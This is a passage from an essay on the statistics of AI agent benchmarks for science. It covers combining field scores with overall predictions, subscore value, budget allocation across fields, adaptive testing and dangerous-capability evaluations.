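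Suppose an agent has a predicted pass rate of 60% in ecology, and the standard deviation of true pass rates around such predictions (τ) is 8 percentage points. If the agent passes one of four ecology tasks, the combined estimate falls only to 57%. If it passes 22 of 50, the estimate falls to 51%, because the larger sample gets more weight.

The smallest squared error is σ²/(n + σ²/τ²), the same as from n + σ²/τ² ecology tasks with no prediction. At τ = 8, adding the overall score therefore reduces the error as much as adding 39 ecology tasks would. With 50 ecology tasks, the typical error is 7.1 points from the field score alone, 8 points from the prediction alone and 5.3 points from both. At the earlier estimate of about $8,000 per task in the first year, 39 tasks would cost more than $300,000. A broad benchmark provides a prediction for every field at once.

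The value of combining the results depends on τ. When τ is 15 points, the overall score provides only as much information as 11 biology tasks would, so a biologist with a 200-task biology benchmark could almost ignore it.

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- **The prediction has no sampling error of its own.** GPT-6 Astra's overall score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Adding 4.5² to τ² lowers the number of tasks needed for equal weight from 39 to 30.
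- **The agent tries each task once.** With three trials per task and the usual ρ of 0.5, the number is 26.
- **The goal is to estimate a pass rate.** When two agents take the same tasks, some of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both equally. If their results correlate at 0.5, about 20 tasks are enough for equal weight.
- **The overall score excludes the ecology tasks.** Otherwise the same results would count twice.
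- **The prediction is right on average.** It will be too low for a model that its developer trained specially for biology.

Adjusting for a field's difficulty requires results from other agents on the same tasks. The adjustment should work fairly well if the same fields are hard for different agents, as they mostly were in *NatureBench*.

### How deep benchmarks improve the prediction

The value of τ for scientific agents is uncertain. Researchers can estimate it by averaging the squared gaps between field scores and their predictions, then subtracting the variance expected from sampling error.

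This estimate is poor when each field has only a few tasks. For example, if a benchmark has four tasks in each of 20 fields and the typical gap is 27 points, the average squared gap is 729. Sampling error accounts for 625 of that, and the remaining 104 suggests that τ is about 10. But this estimate is subject to chance, and even with results from 17 agents, the true value could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 15.

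With 200 tasks in a field, sampling error contributes only 12.5 to the squared gap, so most of the gap is a real deviation. A few domain-specific benchmarks can therefore show how far to trust the overall score in fields that have no deep benchmark. This requires testing the same agents on both the broad and the domain-specific benchmarks.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of weighting on four small language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They repeatedly drew small samples from large question sets and used them to estimate each model's accuracy on individual topics. They compared three estimates: the topic's own score, a prediction based mainly on other topics, and a mixture of the two weighted by the formula above, with τ² estimated from the data.

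The mixture's squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the topic's own score and 20% lower than that of the prediction. The prediction was usually more accurate than the topic's own score for topics with 15 questions or fewer, while the topic's own score was generally more accurate for larger topics. On one set of text-generation tasks, however, the mixture's squared error was 60% higher than that of the topic's own score. The models only answered questions, so the gain may be larger or smaller for agents.

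### Subscores in educational testing

Educational testers have studied the same problem for decades, because students and schools want separate scores for parts of an exam. Their usual starting point is a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s:

estimated true score = average score + reliability × (observed score − average score).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers. The weight w is the same kind of ratio, where the real differences are field deviations. Kelley's formula moves a score toward the average of all test takers, while weighting by w moves it toward the score predicted from the agent's other results.

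*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes that a subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates the test taker's true ability in that subject more accurately than the total score does. In the notation used here, this roughly means that w must be above one half. This approximation is close when agents differ much more in overall ability than in their field deviations.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the criterion to an exam for primary-school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows the fraction by which each method reduces the squared error compared with giving everyone the average score. A value of 1 would be a perfect estimate.

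| Subject | From the subscore | From the total score | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore meets the criterion. For science, the total score estimates a teacher's knowledge of the subject more accurately than the 30 science questions do. But combining the total score with the subscore is more accurate than using either alone in all four subjects, so even a subscore that fails the criterion contains useful information.

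For example, a hypothetical candidate gets 12 mathematics questions right, compared with an average of 19.4, but her total score is close to average. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both.

Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in which 16 had no subscore that met this standard. Simulations suggested that, to meet it, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. The largest field in Terminal-Bench-Science has only eight tasks.

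They also divided the teachers' mathematics and science questions into three short forms, each with ten questions per subject. On one form, 373 people looked strong in science and weak in mathematics. Only about half of them scored higher in science than in mathematics on either of the other forms.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut that test builders can use in advance. If r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test after correcting for noise, then

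value added = 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂.

A subscore is worth reporting if its result is above 1. On one medical exam, a subscore with a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41 with the rest of the test has a result of 1.3. Another, with a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82, has a result of 0.9. Subjects in MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.95 with one another. If a subject correlated that strongly with the rest of a test, its score would need a reliability above 0.95 to be worth reporting.

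These results come from people taking exams, and agents may differ in ways that people do not. For example, a model that refuses most biology questions has much more uneven scores across subjects than most students. Testing companies also have thousands of test takers, whereas a benchmark may have results from only 12 or 17 agents. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores sampling error in the quantities it uses, which matters more with so few agents.

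### Dividing a budget among fields

A benchmark builder with a fixed budget must decide how many tasks to buy in each field. Suppose the final score is a weighted average of field scores. Each field has a weight W, a standard deviation S for results on single tasks, and a cost c per task. With n tasks in each field, the variance of the final score is the sum of W²S²/n over all fields.

One more task in a field reduces this variance by about W²S²/n² and costs c. The budget goes furthest when the last dollar buys the same reduction in every field, so W²S²/(n²c) has to be equal everywhere. The number of tasks in each field should then be proportional to

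WS/√c.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies it to the evaluation of AI models, including cases where some labels or ratings cost more than others.

For example, suppose a benchmark builder has $920,000 to cover three fields. Ecology tasks cost four times as much as tasks in the other two fields, and physics results vary less because the physics tasks allow partial credit.

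| Field | Weight (W) | Spread (S) | Cost per task (c) | Neyman allocation | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.50 | 50 points | $4,000 | 100 tasks | 38 tasks |
| Ecology | 0.25 | 50 points | $16,000 | 25 tasks | 38 tasks |
| Physics | 0.25 | 30 points | $4,000 | 30 tasks | 38 tasks |
| Standard error of the final score | | | | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |

With equal numbers of tasks, the builder would have to spend about $1.4 million to match the precision of the Neyman allocation.

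Builders can estimate S and c from data, but W is a value judgment. A conservation agency might give ecology a weight of 0.6 and the other two fields 0.2 each. The same budget would then buy about 30 chemistry tasks, 45 ecology tasks and 18 physics tasks. Kan and colleagues made such a judgment for GDPx when they selected domains where they expect the best models to have the most impact, rather than those with the largest share of the economy. They therefore left out government and real estate.

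The allocation also minimizes the error of the average, so the scores for individual fields can still be imprecise. With 25 tasks, the ecology score in the table has a standard error of 10 points, which is acceptable when ecology makes up a quarter of the final score but makes the ecology score itself of limited use to an ecologist. If every field score has to be equally precise, the number of tasks in each field should be proportional to S², regardless of weights and costs.

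Builders rarely know the spread, S, at the start. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes estimating it with a small pilot, then dividing the remaining budget by Neyman allocation. A very small pilot can be misleading. If an agent passes 80% of tasks in a field, two pilot tasks have a 68% chance of giving the same result. The estimated spread is then zero, and Neyman allocation assigns the field no more tasks.

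Morikawa and colleagues found that after sparse pilots, rules that treat the estimates as exact can have more than ten times the error of simpler rules. Their own method adds one observation at a time and draws each field's spread at random from the values that are still plausible, so a field with little data sometimes gets a high value and is given another task. In a test on real data, the method lowered squared error by about 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation.

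Estimating the standard deviation S helps little for pass-or-fail tasks because it doesn't vary much over a wide range of pass rates. It is 50 points at a pass rate of 50% and still 40 points at 20% or 80%. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), dividing questions equally among groups cut squared error by about 9% compared with simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman rule cut it by about 16%. Differences in cost and weight can matter much more.

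### A broad screen followed by deep tests

One way to combine the two kinds of benchmark is to give agents a few tasks in every field, then test them in depth in the fields where the results look interesting. The first round costs little to run, but if it has only one task per field, it can't reliably identify the fields where an agent is weak.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks in 18 fields and only 30% in two others. With one task per field, it will fail on average in 1.4 of the two weak fields and 7.2 of the other 18. Testers who follow up each failure would have to examine eight or nine fields, of which about one in six would be weak, and they would miss each weak field 30% of the time.

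With ten tasks per field, evaluators could follow up every field where the agent passes four or fewer. They would find 85% of the weak fields, and more than a third of the fields they followed up would be weak. But this screen requires 200 tasks, and a 30-point weakness is large, nearly four times τ if τ is 8. The ten-task screen would miss a 15-point weakness about half the time.

The teachers' exam had the same problem. About 6,000 people scored in the lowest quarter on ten science questions, which would normally mark them as weak in science. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of them scored above the same cutoff.

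The objection is therefore correct about weak fields, but a screen can still identify weak agents. Twenty tasks, one from each of 20 fields, give an overall score with a standard error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to eliminate an agent that is 40 points behind. Testers can then choose which fields to test in depth based on how much a mistake there would matter, rather than on one or two early failures.

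The follow-up should use new tasks. An agent's weakest results in a screen are partly due to bad luck, so counting them again would exaggerate its weakness in those fields.

### A common core with field modules

In a second design, every agent takes the same core of tasks from all fields, and a field also has a large module if someone will pay for one. Suppose the core has ten tasks in each of 20 fields and five fields also have modules of 100 tasks, for a total of 700 tasks. If τ is 8, combining the overall score with the field results gives a typical error of 7.1 points in a field without a module and 4.1 points in a field with one.

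In the 15 fields without modules, most of the precision comes from the overall score, because each field's own ten tasks reduce the error only from 8 points to 7.1. Ecologists, for example, still get a usable estimate, and they can add a module later without asking chemists to change anything.

Results from different modules are comparable only if the modules share something with the core. If one team runs the ecology module on five agents and another runs the chemistry module on five different ones, a higher average in chemistry could be due to easier tasks or better agents. Running at least some of the same agents, in the same harnesses, on every part of the benchmark helps separate these explanations.

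*SciEvalKit* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a partial example. It is software for running more than 15 existing benchmarks from six sciences, though most of these benchmarks ask questions instead of testing agents. In its comparison, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to 90 on general tasks but below 60 on scientific ones. The paper concludes that models lack specialized skills, but the scientific questions may simply be harder. Running the same models on a common core of tasks of known difficulty could help settle this.

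Keeping scores comparable when tasks change is also harder for modules than for the core. Testing companies repeat some old questions in each new exam to put the scores on the same scale. Sinharay and colleagues note that this usually works for the total score but not for subscores, because too few of the repeated questions belong to any one subject. Each module would therefore need enough repeated tasks of its own.

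### Adaptive selection of tasks

In adaptive testing, the agent's results so far determine its next task. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) does this with item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. The researchers first use earlier agents' results to estimate each task's difficulty and its slope, a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. If the new agent has an estimated probability p of passing a task, the expected information from that task is

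a²p(1 − p).

The system picks the task with the highest value, runs it, updates its estimate of the agent's ability and repeats. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of passing has a value of 0.25a². At a 95% chance, the value is less than 0.05a², so it takes about five such tasks to learn as much.

A small selection of tasks may be better at ranking agents than at estimating their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that most practical uses, such as choosing a model or a harness, require only the ranking. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, also try to estimate agents' scores on the full benchmark. Using 10% of the tasks, their method had a lower average error than the alternatives on three of four software benchmarks.

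Adaptive selection is less attractive for new scientific benchmarks. It needs results from many earlier agents, which a new benchmark lacks, and 10% of Terminal-Bench-Science is only seven tasks. Choosing the tasks that are most informative about overall ability could also leave out ecology entirely, so testers who want field scores need to set a minimum number of tasks per field.

It also reduces the cost of running agents, but not the cost of writing tasks. In the earlier estimate for 200 tasks in one field, cutting the cost of running agents by 90% would save only about 6% of the first-year total. The savings matter more to a company that tests every new version of its agent on an existing benchmark.

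### Choosing an agent for a laboratory

An ecology laboratory is comparing two agents. From their overall scores, it expects Agent X to pass 68% of ecology tasks and Agent Y to pass 63%. It then looks at their results in ecology, with τ at 8 points:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the overall score | 68% | 63% |
| If there are four ecology tasks: passes | 2 (50%) | 3 (75%) |
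| Combined estimate | 66% | 64% |
| If there are 50 ecology tasks: passes | 26 (52%) | 32 (64%) |
| Combined estimate | 59% | 64% |

Fifty tasks are enough to overturn the overall ranking, though four are not. With 50, the chance that Agent Y is truly better in ecology is about 73%. That would not count as a significant difference in a scientific paper, but the laboratory has to pick one of the two agents. If they cost the same and it can switch later, it should choose Agent Y.

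The laboratory should test the exact model and harness it plans to use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from 22 agent benchmarks and measured how reliably they rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. For nine of those benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of harness. The high figures cover a wide range of agents, so the benchmarks may not be able to separate the best two.

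The laboratory's own past projects are also useful tests, even if it can turn only four or five of them into tasks. That is too few to rank similar agents, but the tasks may reveal that an agent refuses the work or cannot open the laboratory's files.

### Tracking general progress

A government office that wants to know how fast agents are improving across science has the opposite problem. If it takes N tasks from K fields and uses the average to estimate ability across science, the squared error is roughly

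τ²/K + σ²/N.

With τ at 8 and 200 tasks from one field, the typical error is 8.7 points. Adding more tasks from that field cannot bring the error below 8, because the agent's deviation in that field remains. Spreading the same 200 tasks over 20 fields reduces the error to 4.0 points, which is the clearest reason for having broad benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They estimate that a single benchmark ranks models across varied agent tasks with a reliability of about 0.44, compared with 0.75 for the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to a single benchmark would have raised its reliability for ranking models by at most 0.10, largely because each benchmark had been run in only two or three harnesses.

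Running only some tasks from each benchmark can also make broad testing cheaper. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

They then checked their combined estimate of each model's ability against four benchmarks they had not used. Its rankings had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The nine benchmarks also include web browsing and customer service, so the results may differ for a purely scientific set.

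Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations, increased the uncertainty more than removing any other benchmark. A good domain-specific benchmark can likewise reduce uncertainty in a broad index if enough agents have scores on both it and the other benchmarks.

The office should set its field weights in advance and keep them fixed. Otherwise, the index could rise just because the office gave more weight to fields where agents were already good.

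### Judging whether a model has a dangerous ability

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. An average score across many sciences is a poor way to judge this, because a model with an unremarkable average could still be dangerous in one field.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed only the lower threshold, and described the judgment as somewhat uncertain.

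The evidence came from domain-specific tests. In some, people with relevant knowledge worked with the model and assessed its help, while others were automated biology tasks. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, because refusals could hide what the model can do. The card reports Terminal-Bench-Science separately, in a chapter on general capabilities.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence thin. It estimates that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. It criticizes the lack of a third-party check.

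An expert panel is also a sample. If all three members of a panel judged that a model was not dangerous, the 95% Wilson interval would still include the possibility that up to 56% of similar experts disagree.

A broad result can help decide which models need the most testing. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier beyond its stronger models. But whether a weaker model is less dangerous depends on τ, which measures how much a model's relative performance varies between fields. If one model is ten points behind another overall, the chance that it is better in a given field is about 1% when τ is 3 and 19% when τ is 8. Models from the same developer may have more similar strengths, which would lower these figures.

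The weighting formula can also understate a dangerous ability. Suppose that the overall score predicts a pass rate of 40% on a set of hazardous tasks, and the model passes all four that it tries. With τ at 8, the combined estimate is only 46%. That may be the best single guess, but missing a dangerous ability is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. Developers should therefore consider the highest ability compatible with the results, and run more tests when a result is surprisingly good.

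OpenAI followed this approach in its August 2026 decision about its Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that internal evaluations showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out a critical ability, which requires much less evidence than showing that the model had one.
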